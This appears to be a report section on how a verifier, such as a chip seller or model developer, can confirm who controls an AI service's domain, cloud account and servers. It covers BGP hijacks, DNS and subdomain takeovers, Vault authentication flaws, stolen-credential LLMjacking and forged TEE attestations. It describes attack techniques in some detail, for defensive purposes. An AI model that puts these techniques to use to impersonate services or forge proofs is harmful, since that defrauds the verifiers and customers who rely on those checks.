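Simulated routes often differ from real ones, so *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements* (Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 1,500 real hijacks of the researchers' own addresses. In each hijack, two rented servers in different places announced the same block of addresses at the same moment. Five minutes later, the researchers requested a check and recorded which server each of 106 perspectives in Amazon, Microsoft and Google data centres had reached. They could then calculate how any combination of those perspectives would have performed.

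The best combinations stopped just over 87 per cent of the hijacks. They often had more than one perspective in the same region. The rules allow one perspective to disagree, so a lone perspective near the victim can be outvoted, as Singapore was in the example. All the victims and attackers were in one hosting company's data centres, Vultr's. The researchers expect this to make little difference but haven't tested other hosts. An authority can also meet the Forum's rules with a worse combination, so domain holders can't assume they have the 87 per cent protection that a careful authority can achieve.

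Authorities tolerate a disagreement between perspectives so that a failed machine or connection doesn't make them turn away an honest customer. A chip seller or model developer checking a few dozen claimants has less reason to tolerate one. It can require every perspective to agree, and telephone the claimant when one doesn't.

### What several perspectives miss

Extra perspectives don't help against a hijacker who announces a smaller block, because all of them will reach the hijacker. The main defence is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of signed records stating which network may announce a block and how small the announced pieces may be. Networks that check these records discard announcements that contradict them. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) reports that records cover more than 55 per cent of the internet's prefixes, but that only about 30 per cent of networks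 check them. The records also don't protect against a hijacker who claims only to be a neighbour of the rightful network, although the longer path makes other networks less likely to choose the false route.

A diversion close to the victim also can't be seen from a distance. If all traffic to the Johor data centre passes through one telecoms company's network, someone inside that network can answer every perspective in the same way without announcing a false route to the rest of the internet.

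The same happens if an attacker gets into the firm's DNS account. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes how an attacker who can change a domain's records can briefly point the domain at another server to pass a file check, or add the requested record to pass a DNS check. Every perspective gets the attacker's records, because they are now the domain's official ones.

DNSSEC offers narrower protection. It adds signatures to DNS records, so a hijacker who captures traffic to the firm's DNS server can't forge a signed reply without the signing key. This matters because looking up a name involves several DNS servers, and Cimaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker had about five times as many address blocks to target when those servers were included. But only 5.6 per cent of the domains they studied had full DNSSEC protection.

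Since 15 March 2026, authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures from their primary perspective. According to CaptainDNS's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2026), a domain with broken signatures can't get a certificate until its holder repairs them. Domains without DNSSEC can still get certificates. The Forum has exempted some email-based checks from this requirement, as Zacharopoulos (2026) reports in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC094v2*.

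Signing a domain's address record doesn't protect a check that fetches a token file from the web server, because a hijacker can capture traffic to that server. If the token is in a signed DNS record instead, hijacking traffic doesn't help. But someone who breaks into the DNS account can still pass the check, since most DNS providers sign whatever the account holder enters.

### Verifiers that don't issue certificates

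The Forum's rules apply only to certificate authorities. An app directory or a security tester that fetches a token from a single data centre is about as exposed as the authorities were in 2018. Unlike an authority, it can fetch the token over an encrypted connection and require a valid certificate. A hijacker would then first have to obtain a fraudulent certificate, which would mean defeating the checks that an authority makes from several places.

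Such a verifier can also wait before deciding. In 2018, Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed that certificate authorities reject very new routes. Thresholds that would have delayed one legitimate certificate in 800 would have forced a hijacker announcing a smaller block of addresses to keep the attack going for 30 hours, long enough for network engineers to notice. A chip seller deciding on a shipment can get much the same protection by sending fresh challenges at unpredictable times over several days. The KLAYswap attackers, who kept their routes up for a few hours, would probably have failed such a test.

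### Abandoned addresses

Suppose the Johor firm once ran a trial version of its service at test.example.com on a rented cloud server, then returned the server but forgot to delete the DNS record. The cloud provider assigns the address to its next customer, who now receives everything that visitors send to test.example.com. Engineers call the leftover entry a dangling record. Some cloud services also let customers choose a name for a website or storage area. When the firm gives up such a name, an attacker may be able to register it directly, rather than waiting to be assigned the right address by chance.

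The new customer can pass a file check for test.example.com immediately. The route is correct, and every perspective reaches the same machine. DNSSEC makes no difference, because the firm did publish the DNS record. The check correctly shows that the customer controls the server behind the name, but the firm never meant the customer to have that control.

Borgolte and colleagues examined this threat to certificates in *Cloud Strife* (2018). *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) analyses fraudulent certificates that attackers obtained for subdomains they had taken over, and describes getting one as trivial after the takeover. Some hosting services, including Microsoft's Azure, offer certificates for customers' domains through their hosting control panels.

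The certificate can be more useful to an attacker than the abandoned site itself. Browsers often send a subdomain its parent domain's cookies, including those that keep users logged in. They send cookies marked "secure" only over an encrypted connection, so an attacker needs a certificate to collect them. A forgotten test site could therefore expose the accounts of example.com users.

The simplest fix is to delete the DNS record before giving up the server. Cloud providers can help by making a new customer prove control of a domain before attaching it to a resource, and by waiting before they reassign a name or address. The double test of api.example.com, which requires the answer in DNS as well as in a file, also protects a verifier, since the new customer can't edit the firm's DNS records.

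### Bare addresses and the age of a proof

Some endpoints have no domain name, so customers connect to a numerical address. An authority can issue a certificate for that address after checking that the applicant controls the machine there, and the Forum's rules on multiple perspectives cover these checks too. When the token is a file at that address, the check doesn't use DNS, so neither a DNS token nor DNSSEC can help.

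Most tenants rent their addresses from a cloud provider. If the Johor firm rents an address for a week and gets a 47-day certificate for it on the first day, the certificate will still work for 40 days after the firm gives the address up, even if another tenant is using it by then. To misuse the certificate, the firm would also have to divert the new tenant's traffic, but it would already have the certificate it needed to impersonate that tenant. A six-day certificate would have expired before the firm left.

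Names change hands more slowly, but the same problem arises. The 47 days in the example is the maximum lifetime that CaptainDNS says TLS certificates will have by 2029. The evidence behind a certificate can also be older than the certificate's lifetime. If an authority may reuse a check for *R* days and issues certificates that last *L* days, the last certificate it can base on that check expires *R* + *L* days after the check. With *R* = 10 and *L* = 47, someone could be relying on a check that is 57 days old.

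A verifier that repeats its check every *d* days can miss a change of control for up to *d* days, or *d*/2 days on average if the change is equally likely at any time. With monthly checks, the average delay is about two weeks. That may be acceptable for a company's main domain, but a cloud address can pass to a new tenant within minutes. A security tester should therefore repeat the check immediately before each test, and stop if the address behind the name has changed since the client gave permission.

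## Proving control of a cloud account

The Johor firm says that the cloud account behind api.example.com is its own. Suppose the account is with Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the firm gives the verifier the account number, 123456789012. Knowing the number doesn't prove that the firm controls the account. Suppliers and former employees often know a firm's account number, because the full names of many cloud resources contain it. AWS advises customers to be careful about sharing account numbers, but says they are "not considered secret, sensitive, or confidential information".

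An account number is evidence when it comes from the provider. In a sound proof, the claimant does something that requires access to the account, and the provider tells the verifier which account it happened in.

An account contains users, which represent people or programs, and roles, which are sets of permissions that someone can take on for a limited time. Each role has a trust policy, which lists who may take it on and under what conditions.

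### Creating something on request

The simplest proof works like placing a token at a web address. The verifier sends a nonce, and the claimant either creates a resource with the nonce in its name or adds the nonce to an existing machine as a tag (a text label). The verifier then looks for the nonce. If the provider lists the tag on a machine in account 123456789012, someone with write access to that machine added it after the verifier issued the nonce.

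The verifier has to use the provider's own systems to check the account. If the claimant creates a public storage folder, the verifier can see it but often can't see which account it belongs to. An impostor could therefore create the folder in their own account and put the Johor firm's account number in its name.

Vault, a program from the software company HashiCorp, has an option that works this way. Vault stores passwords and keys and gives them to other programs once they have proved their identity. According to HashiCorp's *AWS Auth Method*, Vault can generate a tag for an administrator to attach to a machine. When the machine logs in, Vault looks up the tag using its own read access to the account and refuses the login if the tag is missing. The tag includes a fingerprint made with a secret key, so the administrator can't edit it to give the machine more permissions.

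This is weak evidence about the account as a whole, because many companies let junior staff and automated tools label machines.

### Lending the verifier a role

Since the verifier needs some access anyway, the claimant can grant it directly. The verifier sends its own account number and an external ID, an identifier it generated for this claimant. The claimant creates a role with a few read permissions, enters both values in the trust policy and replies with the role's name. The verifier requests the role from AWS, receives temporary credentials and uses them to get the role's account number from AWS.

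As the security company Praetorian points out, neither side has to share a secret key. Creating a role is better evidence of control than adding a tag, because it usually requires broad administrative permissions. The verifier can also repeat the check until the claimant deletes the role. But the role gives the verifier, and anyone who breaks into the verifier's systems, a way into the claimant's account, so it should allow very little.

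### The confused deputy

Lending a role creates a new problem if the verifier has several customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* illustrates it with a company that monitors other companies' spending, but an auditor who checks control of accounts would face the same problem.

Suppose the Johor firm has created a role for the auditor to use. An impostor also becomes a customer of the auditor. When the auditor asks for the name of a role in the impostor's account, the impostor gives the name of the Johor firm's role, which they have learned or guessed. The auditor asks AWS for that role, and AWS grants it because the role's trust policy lists the auditor. The auditor then records that the impostor controls the Johor firm's account, and may send the impostor a report on its contents. Security engineers call the auditor a confused deputy because it has unknowingly used its permissions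 on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The external ID prevents this. The auditor assigns the ID 12345 to the Johor firm and 67890 to the impostor. The firm's trust policy accepts the auditor only if the request contains 12345. When the auditor acts for the impostor, it sends 67890 and AWS refuses the request. The impostor can't change the number, because the auditor's own software adds it.

Panther, a security software company, notes that external IDs have to be unique but don't have to be secret. The auditor must choose them, because an impostor who could choose their own would use the real customer's ID. A customer may also forget to require the ID in the role's trust policy, and the role will then accept any ID. AWS therefore advises companies in the auditor's position to try each new role without the correct ID, and to save the role's name only if that attempt fails. Alibaba Cloud offers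 external IDs for the same purpose.

Like a DNS-PERSIST-01 record, an ID that stays the same for years doesn't show who controls the account today. A verifier can fix this by issuing a new ID for every check, so the claimant has to edit the trust policy each time.

A cloud provider's own services can be confused deputies too. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, can deliver its records to storage in a different account. If that storage accepts everything from CloudTrail, anyone who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail deliver records from their own account to it. A verifier that collects these records as evidence should accept them only when CloudTrail is acting for the account being verified.

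### A signed request that the verifier forwards

Vault's usual method for AWS needs no new role or tag. Programs that use AWS sign each request with a secret key. The signature is an HMAC, a fingerprint computed from the message and a secret that both the sender and AWS can use. There is no public key, so an outsider can't check the signature. Vault gets round this by having AWS check it:

1. The verifier gives the claimant a value *v* that identifies the verifier.
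2. The claimant prepares a request for GetCallerIdentity, an AWS function that returns the identity of whoever signed the request. The request includes *v* and the time *t*.
3. The claimant computes HMAC(*k*, request), where *k* is derived from its secret key, and sends the request and signature to the verifier instead of to AWS.
4. The verifier forwards both to AWS.
5. AWS checks the signature and returns the account number and the name of the user or role. The verifier compares these with the claim.

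AWS rejects the request after 15 minutes. Before then, a thief could copy a request sent to a poorly protected test server and use it to log in to a more important one. Including *v* prevents this if the signature covers it. HashiCorp suggests using the server's DNS name, but Vault doesn't require any value unless the administrator sets one. A verifier building its own version could add a nonce to *v* to prevent replay even within the 15 minutes.

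This method also accepts very weak credentials. According to HashiCorp's documentation, AWS doesn't appear to require any permission to call GetCallerIdentity. A key will pass even if it is used without the second-device confirmation that a company requires for staff logins, or if it belongs to a monitoring tool that can't change anything in the account. A verifier interested in administrative control should accept only a role that it knows has administrative permissions.

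### What exactly did AWS confirm?

Wilhelm (2020), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, found a way to log in to Vault as someone else without stealing a key or forging a signature.

Vault always forwarded the signed request to AWS's real address, so an attacker couldn't redirect it to their own server. But Vault didn't check that the request was for GetCallerIdentity. The same AWS service had eight functions, and one of them included text from the requester in its reply. An attacker could use their own account to sign a request for that function and supply text that looked like an identity statement. Vault skipped the rest of the reply and accepted the text. The attacker only needed to know the name of a role that Vault trusted.

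AWS had checked the signature properly and answered the request it received. The mistake was to treat everything in AWS's reply as verified by AWS. HashiCorp fixed the flaw in August 2020 by accepting only requests for GetCallerIdentity, limiting what else a request could contain and checking the reply more strictly. Wilhelm still thought the method error-prone, since it depends on details of an AWS service that Amazon could change at any time. He said HashiCorp had resorted to it because AWS had no straightforward way for a program to prove its identity to an outside service.

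Even a correct reply from GetCallerIdentity can include a session name that AWS hasn't verified, because whoever takes on a role chooses that name. When AWS gives a role to a rented machine, it uses the machine's ID as the session name, so Vault can be set to infer from the name which machine is logging in. But anyone else allowed to take on the role can enter the same ID.

AWS does establish the account number, but this helps only if the verifier compares it with the right one. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-30* (2025) describes another flaw in Vault. Vault kept a store of active connections to AWS and didn't check the account number when it looked one up. In some configurations, while a legitimate user had an active session, an attacker could log in with a role of the same name in a different account. The flaw had existed since version 0.6.0, and HashiCorp fixed it in October 2025.

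### Identity tokens

Some providers issue short-lived identity tokens that a verifier can check without forwarding anything. The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a small signed file with named fields. Its fields identify who made the token (the issuer), who it describes (the subject) and who should accept it (the audience), and give the time it expires.

The verifier gives the claimant an audience value. The claimant's program requests a token with that value from the provider, which signs the token with its private key. The verifier checks the signature with the provider's public key, then compares the token's fields with the values it expects. If the signature is valid and the fields match, the provider has recently issued a token for that verifier to someone with access to the named identity. If the claimant can choose the audience freely, the value can also include a nonce.

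As with signed agent cards, the verifier has to decide in advance which issuers it trusts. Wilhelm set up his own issuer for his demonstration. Without the audience field, which prevents relay, an online shop that received a token from the Johor firm could pass it on to the verifier and pose as the firm. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Hashicorp/Vault package* lists a 2024 flaw in which Vault could accept a token with the wrong audience. HashiCorp has fixed this flaw too.

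Wilhelm also found a flaw in how Vault handled two kinds of tokens from Google's cloud. Google signs the first kind, which describes a rented machine, and customers can't alter the description. Customers sign the second kind with the key of a service account, an identity meant for programs, and can write anything in it. Vault processed both kinds with the same code and accepted a machine description in either, so an attacker could describe someone else's machine in a token signed with their own key. Vault checked that the machine existed, but this didn't prevent the attack because the machine was real.

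### Signed documents about a machine

AWS also gives every rented machine an instance identity document, a signed description of the machine and the account it belongs to. A verifier can check the signature with a public key from AWS.

The document is hard to forge but easy to copy, because every user and program on the machine can read it by default. It rarely changes and contains no nonce or audience, so a contractor who saved a copy last year could present it today. Vault reduces the risk by checking with AWS that the machine is still running and by trusting the first client to present the document. It gives that client a nonce and requires it at every later login. If a thief logs in first, the rightful client is locked out and can report the problem. This helps a company notice a theft on its own machines, but a verifier that deals with a claimant only once has no locked-out client to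 alert it. Such a verifier should treat the document as a description of a machine and use one of the other methods to find out who controls the account.

### Stolen accounts

All these methods identify someone who can use a credential. That person may not be the rightful holder, meaning the customer who has the contract with the provider or someone acting with that customer's permission.

In 2024 the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking, from "large language model" (LLM), for using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Sysdig observed costs approaching US$100,000 a day on accounts running a model that was expensive at the time.

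In May 2026, an intruder obtained a long-term key to a company's cloud account. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes the case, based on a report by the security company CrowdStrike. The intruder checked the key's permissions and found it couldn't reach the provider's AI models, so they obtained temporary credentials and gave themselves more permissions. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the provider's limits slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from the intruder's own paying customers. CrowdStrike doesn't give the final bill.

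According to SiliconANGLE, the intruder had become an administrator and had filled in the use-case form that the provider requires before it unlocks the models. The intruder could also have tagged a machine, granted a verifier a role and signed an identity request.

It is harder to tell how common this is. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) reports that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose 171 per cent in the year to June 2026, but that figure also covers cryptocurrency mining and other theft. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems in December 2025 and January 2026. Those decoys imitated AI services left open to the internet, so the figure is weak evidence about stolen accounts. Vendors use the term LLMjacking for both the abuse of open services and the abuse of stolen accounts. The companies that publish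 these figures also sell protection against the attacks they count.

*LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how resellers put a relay server in front of several stolen accounts. Buyers see one address and never learn whose credentials are behind it. A claimant could use such a relay to offer a working AI endpoint without having an account of its own, and a verifier that tested only the endpoint would not detect this.

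In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over such a business, run by a group it calls Storm-2139. The court let it seize a website that the group relied on. Members began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One sender claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious interest in making others look bad. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's description of the group consists of a plaintiff's allegations, but the case suggests how much work it takes to trace a misused account to a person.

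Shorter-lived credentials would reduce the number of thefts. In a statement quoted by SC Media, AWS tells customers to avoid long-term keys where they can and have their software use temporary ones. A verifier can't impose that on every claimant, but it can contact the company at a telephone number or address it had before the check began and ask whether the company knows about the request. It can also ask the provider to confirm who the customer is, if the customer agrees. Repeating the check a week later helps too, because the owner may have noticed the bill and cancelled the key by then.

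### Administrators above the account

An account's administrator may not fully control it. Large companies usually group their accounts into an organisation, with one account in charge of the rest. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes service control policies, which set the maximum permissions for users and roles in the organisation's accounts. If a policy forbids the use of AI models, an account's administrator can't override it. The account in charge may also keep a role in each of the others that lets its own staff log in as administrators.

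Companies with no ownership link to the customer can have similar powers. A reseller buys cloud services, bills its own customers for them, and may keep their accounts inside its own organisation. A managed service firm runs its clients' accounts, often through a role like the one lent to the verifier but with far more permissions. Its engineers could pass every test in this section for a client's account. They would be rightful holders if the client had asked them to take part, but not if they were presenting the account as their own firm's.

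A verifier can find some of these parties by reading the account's settings. With the right permission, it can see whether the account belongs to an organisation, which account manages that organisation, and which roles outsiders may take on. The settings don't show the contract terms, so the verifier has to ask who may close the account, demand access to it or give permission for a security test.

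### The account behind api.example.com

Lending the verifier a role is the best of these proofs for the Johor firm. It requires more authority inside the account than a tag or a signed request does, and it lets the verifier see how the service is set up.

The verifier generates a new external ID and sends it to a contact at the firm, whom it reached using a telephone number it obtained independently. The firm creates a role that can read the account's organisation, roles, public addresses and load balancer settings. The verifier first tries the role with a wrong ID, and AWS refuses. The verifier then uses the right ID, and AWS grants the role and reports that the role is in account 123456789012.

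Suppose the settings show that the account belongs to an organisation run by a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The verifier calls the reseller, which confirms that the Johor firm is its customer and that two of the reseller's own engineers can log in as administrators. The verifier now knows that both the firm and the reseller can administer the account. These checks don't establish whether the firm is what its company papers say it is.

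The verifier also looks up api.example.com in DNS and finds an address that AWS lists in the same account. This connects the account to the endpoint, which the token at the web address couldn't do. The load balancer's settings then show where requests for the model go next. If they go to machines in the account, the model may well be running there, although those machines could pass requests on to someone else. If they go to an address outside the account, the firm has proved control of an account that only forwards customers' prompts, and the verifier needs to find out who runs the machines at that address.

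## Hardware attestation and who holds the machine

Suppose the load balancer in the Johor firm's cloud account sends model requests to an address outside the account, and the firm says the machines there are its own servers in Johor. The verifier has no login for these servers, but it can ask each one for an attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the machine's hardware.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties standard names. The machine that produces the statement is the attester, and the statement is its evidence. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the attester's key. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the right software should produce. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsement and the reference values, then passes its result to a relying party, which decides what to do. One organisation can have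 several of these roles. For example, a developer that has licensed its model to the Johor firm could be both verifier and relying party, and send the model's decryption key only to servers that pass.

### One attestation, step by step

A virtual machine is a computer created in software, and one server can run several. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the rest of the server's software, including the operator's, from accessing it. Engineers call this confidential computing and the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cloud customers use it to keep their data from the provider's administrators.

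Suppose the Johor server runs its model in a confidential virtual machine built with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). An attestation then works roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce *n*.
2. Software in the virtual machine computes *D* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *K*), where *K* is the public key of the web server running there, and gives *D* to the processor. TDX statements have a 64-byte field for data of the virtual machine's choosing, and *D* fills it exactly.
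3. The processor produces a report containing *D* and the measurements *M*, which are fingerprints of the software that has started in the virtual machine.
4. The quoting enclave, an Intel program on the same server, signs the report with an attestation key *a*. According to Intel, it first verifies that the report came from that server. The result is a quote, consisting of *M*, *D* and Sign(*a*, *M* ‖ *D*).
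5. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to Intel's root certificate, which it already has.
6. It recomputes *D*, compares *M* with the reference values and checks that the processor's firmware is up to date.

The measurements build up as the machine starts. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting that. Each new measurement *m* changes a register *r* as follows, where *H* is a hash function:

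*r*ₙₑw = *H*(*r*ₒₗd ‖ *m*)

Software can add measurements to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the measurement that the previous stage took of it.

A correct measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual explains in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs its measurements, but keeps the source code private. A customer can confirm that a machine started with the firmware Google intended, but has to reverse engineer the firmware to learn what it does. In Microsoft's cloud, the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software underneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published source code for this layer, but outsiders can't confirm that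 the running version matches it.

### What each kind of hardware signs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), found in many ordinary computers, is a security chip with its own key pair and a set of measurement registers. Cloud companies provide virtual TPMs, which imitate the chip in software and are only as trustworthy as the software that runs them. AMD's equivalent of Intel's TDX is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips also have built-in signing keys, and Nvidia supplies the certificates and reference values for checking the attestations they sign.

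| Hardware | What it signs | What the signature leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | The verifier's nonce and the values in its registers | Any software that nothing on the machine measured, because a TPM takes no measurements itself |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial state, four registers that can record later software, and 64 bytes of chosen data | Any later software that nothing in the virtual machine measured |
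| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's state at launch, the chip's identity number and some chosen data | Everything that loads after launch |
| Nvidia GPU | The verifier's nonce and measurements of the chip's firmware and settings | The program using the chip, and the server around it |

An AI server therefore needs several statements. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on. Software in the confidential virtual machine would be the lead attester and collect statements from the server's eight AI chips. For the Johor firm's cluster, the verifier would need at least 128 statements from processors and 1,024 from AI chips. Because an AI chip's statement doesn't identify the server the chip is in, the verifier depends on the processor's statement to show that the software collecting the chips'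 statements is trustworthy.

### Connecting the web address to the machine

Attested TLS connects api.example.com to a machine by including *K* in the signed data. The verifier opens a TLS connection to the address, takes *K* from the site's certificate and recomputes *D*. A certificate authority has tied *K* to the name, and the connection shows that the server can use the matching private key. If *D* matches the quote, the quote ties *K* to a machine running known software.

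The connection between address and machine depends on how well the private key is protected. The verifier needs to know that the measured software creates the key inside the virtual machine and can't export it. Many load balancers decrypt traffic, and then the site's certificate contains the load balancer's key and the comparison fails. To avoid this, the firm would have to set its load balancer to pass traffic through without decrypting it.

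Attested TLS can also help rule out forwarding, which the checks on the cloud account did not. If the verifier has read the measured software's source code and found nothing that sends prompts elsewhere, it has good evidence that the machine answers them itself. If the measurements also cover the model's files, they can help identify the model.

Some designs put only the nonce in the signed data. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how an attacker can then obtain a genuine machine's statement, present it in their own connection to the customer and read everything that passes through. Including the server's public key in the signed data prevents this unless the private key leaks. An attacker can also divert the connection to a different machine running identical software. Sakurai argues that this is harmful only if the attacker has physical access to that machine, since the software is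 equally trustworthy on both.

### The cuckoo attack

A valid quote shows that a genuine processor is running known software, but not where the processor is or who can open the server. The Ritual engineer says he could run Google's published firmware in a basement lab and get a TDX attestation that looked exactly like one from Google's data centre.

This makes relay possible. The Johor firm could rent a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company in another country, install the expected software and forward the verifier's nonce to it. The quote would be fresh and the signature valid. If the web server's key was also on the rented machine, even the attested TLS check would pass. Only the firm's statement that it owned the machine and that the machine was in Johor would be false.

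Parno described the problem in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* and called it the cuckoo attack. In his version, Alice wants to know whether her own computer is safe to use. Malicious software on it forwards her challenge to a TPM the attacker has, which returns a valid answer. The TPM maker's certificate doesn't help, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, not which computer that TPM is in.

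Parno uses formal logic to find the faulty step in Alice's reasoning. She knows that nobody has tampered with her computer *C*. It reports that it contains the TPM *T*, and she accepts this rule:

CompSaysOn(*C*, *T*) → On(*T*, *C*)

In words, if *C* reports that *T* is installed on it, then *T* is installed on it. Alice concludes that *T* is in a physically secure computer, so she trusts *T*, and *T* vouches for the software on *C*. But *T* is actually in the attacker's machine, which is not secure, so by her other rules she should trust neither *T* nor *C*. The contradiction disappears if she uses a different rule:

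TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonSaysOn(*p*, *T*, *C*) → On(*T*, *C*)

Alice now believes that the TPM is in the computer only if someone she trusts has told her so. Parno suggests, for example, that the manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the TPM's key on the computer's case.

He also shows why two fixes that seem simpler fail. Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted the private key from their own TPM and copied it into the malicious software. Timing the answer didn't work with the TPMs of 2008 because they took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Locating AI chips by signal delay therefore requires hardware that answers much faster or very predictably.

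### Signing keys taken from genuine machines

In the attack Parno described, the attacker could forward challenges to a genuine TPM, and needed to extract that TPM's private key only if Alice's computer was offline. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a modern server could extract its attestation key cheaply.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* summarises two of the attacks. WireTap, published that September, worked against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, on servers with DDR4 memory. In less than 45 minutes, with equipment costing under US$1,000, the researchers gained the ability to forge statements that passed Intel's standard checks. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret shared only with machines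 accepted as genuine. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, also required access to the inside of the server.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended this work to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, using equipment that cost about the same. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says it takes three and adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. A firm that owns and runs its servers already has that control and physical access.

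The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed with Intel's highest trust status. Someone with a stolen key could therefore claim to be running any software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, allowing AI workloads to run without its protections. This did not require stealing the Nvidia chip's own key. As the composite design suggests, the AI chips' genuine attestations are much less useful when the attestation of the software in charge is false.

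Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work didn't change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope and planned no fix. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But the weakness comes from the design of the memory encryption, so Intel can't fix it with a firmware update, and it will remain for as long as the affected processors are in use.

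The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, whose guards and access controls keep strangers away from the servers. It helps someone checking the Johor firm much less, because the firm making the claim also holds the servers. Its attestation is fair evidence that it can use a genuine processor, but much weaker evidence of what that processor is running.

Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

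### Vouching for a processor's owner

Most current fixes follow Parno's second rule. A trusted party states which processors it owns or has seen, and the verifier checks whether the processor in the quote is one of them.

Checking a processor's identity number against a trusted party's list works even against many stolen keys. The chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the identity number of the processor it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from their own server can lie about the software but can't give the server another processor's number. If the server's number isn't on the list, the verifier rejects the statement.

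Large cloud companies can vouch for their machines in different ways. AWS signs the whole attestation for its Nitro system, though Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as TDX does. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPMs in its cloud. AMD can give a registered cloud company's machines a signing key whose certificate names that company. Google had nothing comparable for ordinary TDX machines until recently. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, reports that Google now has a public registry where a verifier can look up a processor's number to check whether the processor belongs to Google.

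Smaller owners can use Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The endorsement uses an identity number that changes if the owner resets the machine, so a reset after a suspected key theft makes the old endorsement useless to the thief.

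Intel's scheme covers only Intel processors. Sakurai, who works for the confidential computing company Acompany, proposes a version that also covers AMD and Arm. An organisation issues a certificate for each of its processors and can revoke the certificate as soon as it sells the machine. In Sakurai's tests, checking the certificate added about five milliseconds to an attestation on TDX. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

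Both schemes depend on the organisation's honesty and on how well it guards its machines. A bank can use them to show its customers that a server is in its own data centre. But if the Johor firm endorses its own servers, the verifier learns only that the firm claims to own them. The firm could also endorse processors in another country, since an endorsement of ownership doesn't have to include a location.

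The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, uses outside witnesses instead. Its members plan a shared public registry that matches processor numbers to the buildings where the machines run. According to zkVerify (2025), a member, several members must check each entry through site visits and audits, and sign it. This is better evidence about a firm that might lie. But the Ritual engineer found that only the human-witness level was operating in 2026, that the registry had no public search function, and that visiting every processor wouldn't work at scale. A witness's statement also becomes outdated when someone moves the server.

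### Data centre execution assurance

A list of processors doesn't show whether the software beneath the virtual machine is in an approved state. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose data centre execution assurance (DCEA), a method for checking both the software's state and the machine's location. Despite the paper's title, DCEA is separate from the alliance's registry, although the alliance plans to adopt it for a later level.

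DCEA combines a TDX quote with a statement from a TPM certified by the data centre's operator. Simply asking for both would allow what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. An attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home, forward only the TPM requests to a legitimate server in the cloud, and present the two genuine statements together.

The stronger version of DCEA is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs the software beneath the virtual machines:

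1. When the server starts, its processor measures this software and records the result in the server's hardware TPM.
2. The server creates a virtual TPM with its own signing key. The hardware TPM signs a fingerprint of this key, and the key works only while the registers contain the approved measurements.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes the same fingerprint in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks that both statements contain its nonce, that the fingerprints match and that the overlapping measurements agree. It then follows the TPM's certificate to the data centre's operator.

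The operator's certificate for the TPM identifies the server, which the matching measurements alone wouldn't do because two servers running the same software produce the same values.

Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that if the verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM are on the same physical server. They assumed an attacker who controls all the server's ordinary software and every message, but can't open the server, extract keys or forge hardware signatures. They also analysed six kinds of software attack, including forged measurements and substituted keys, and concluded that DCEA stops them all.

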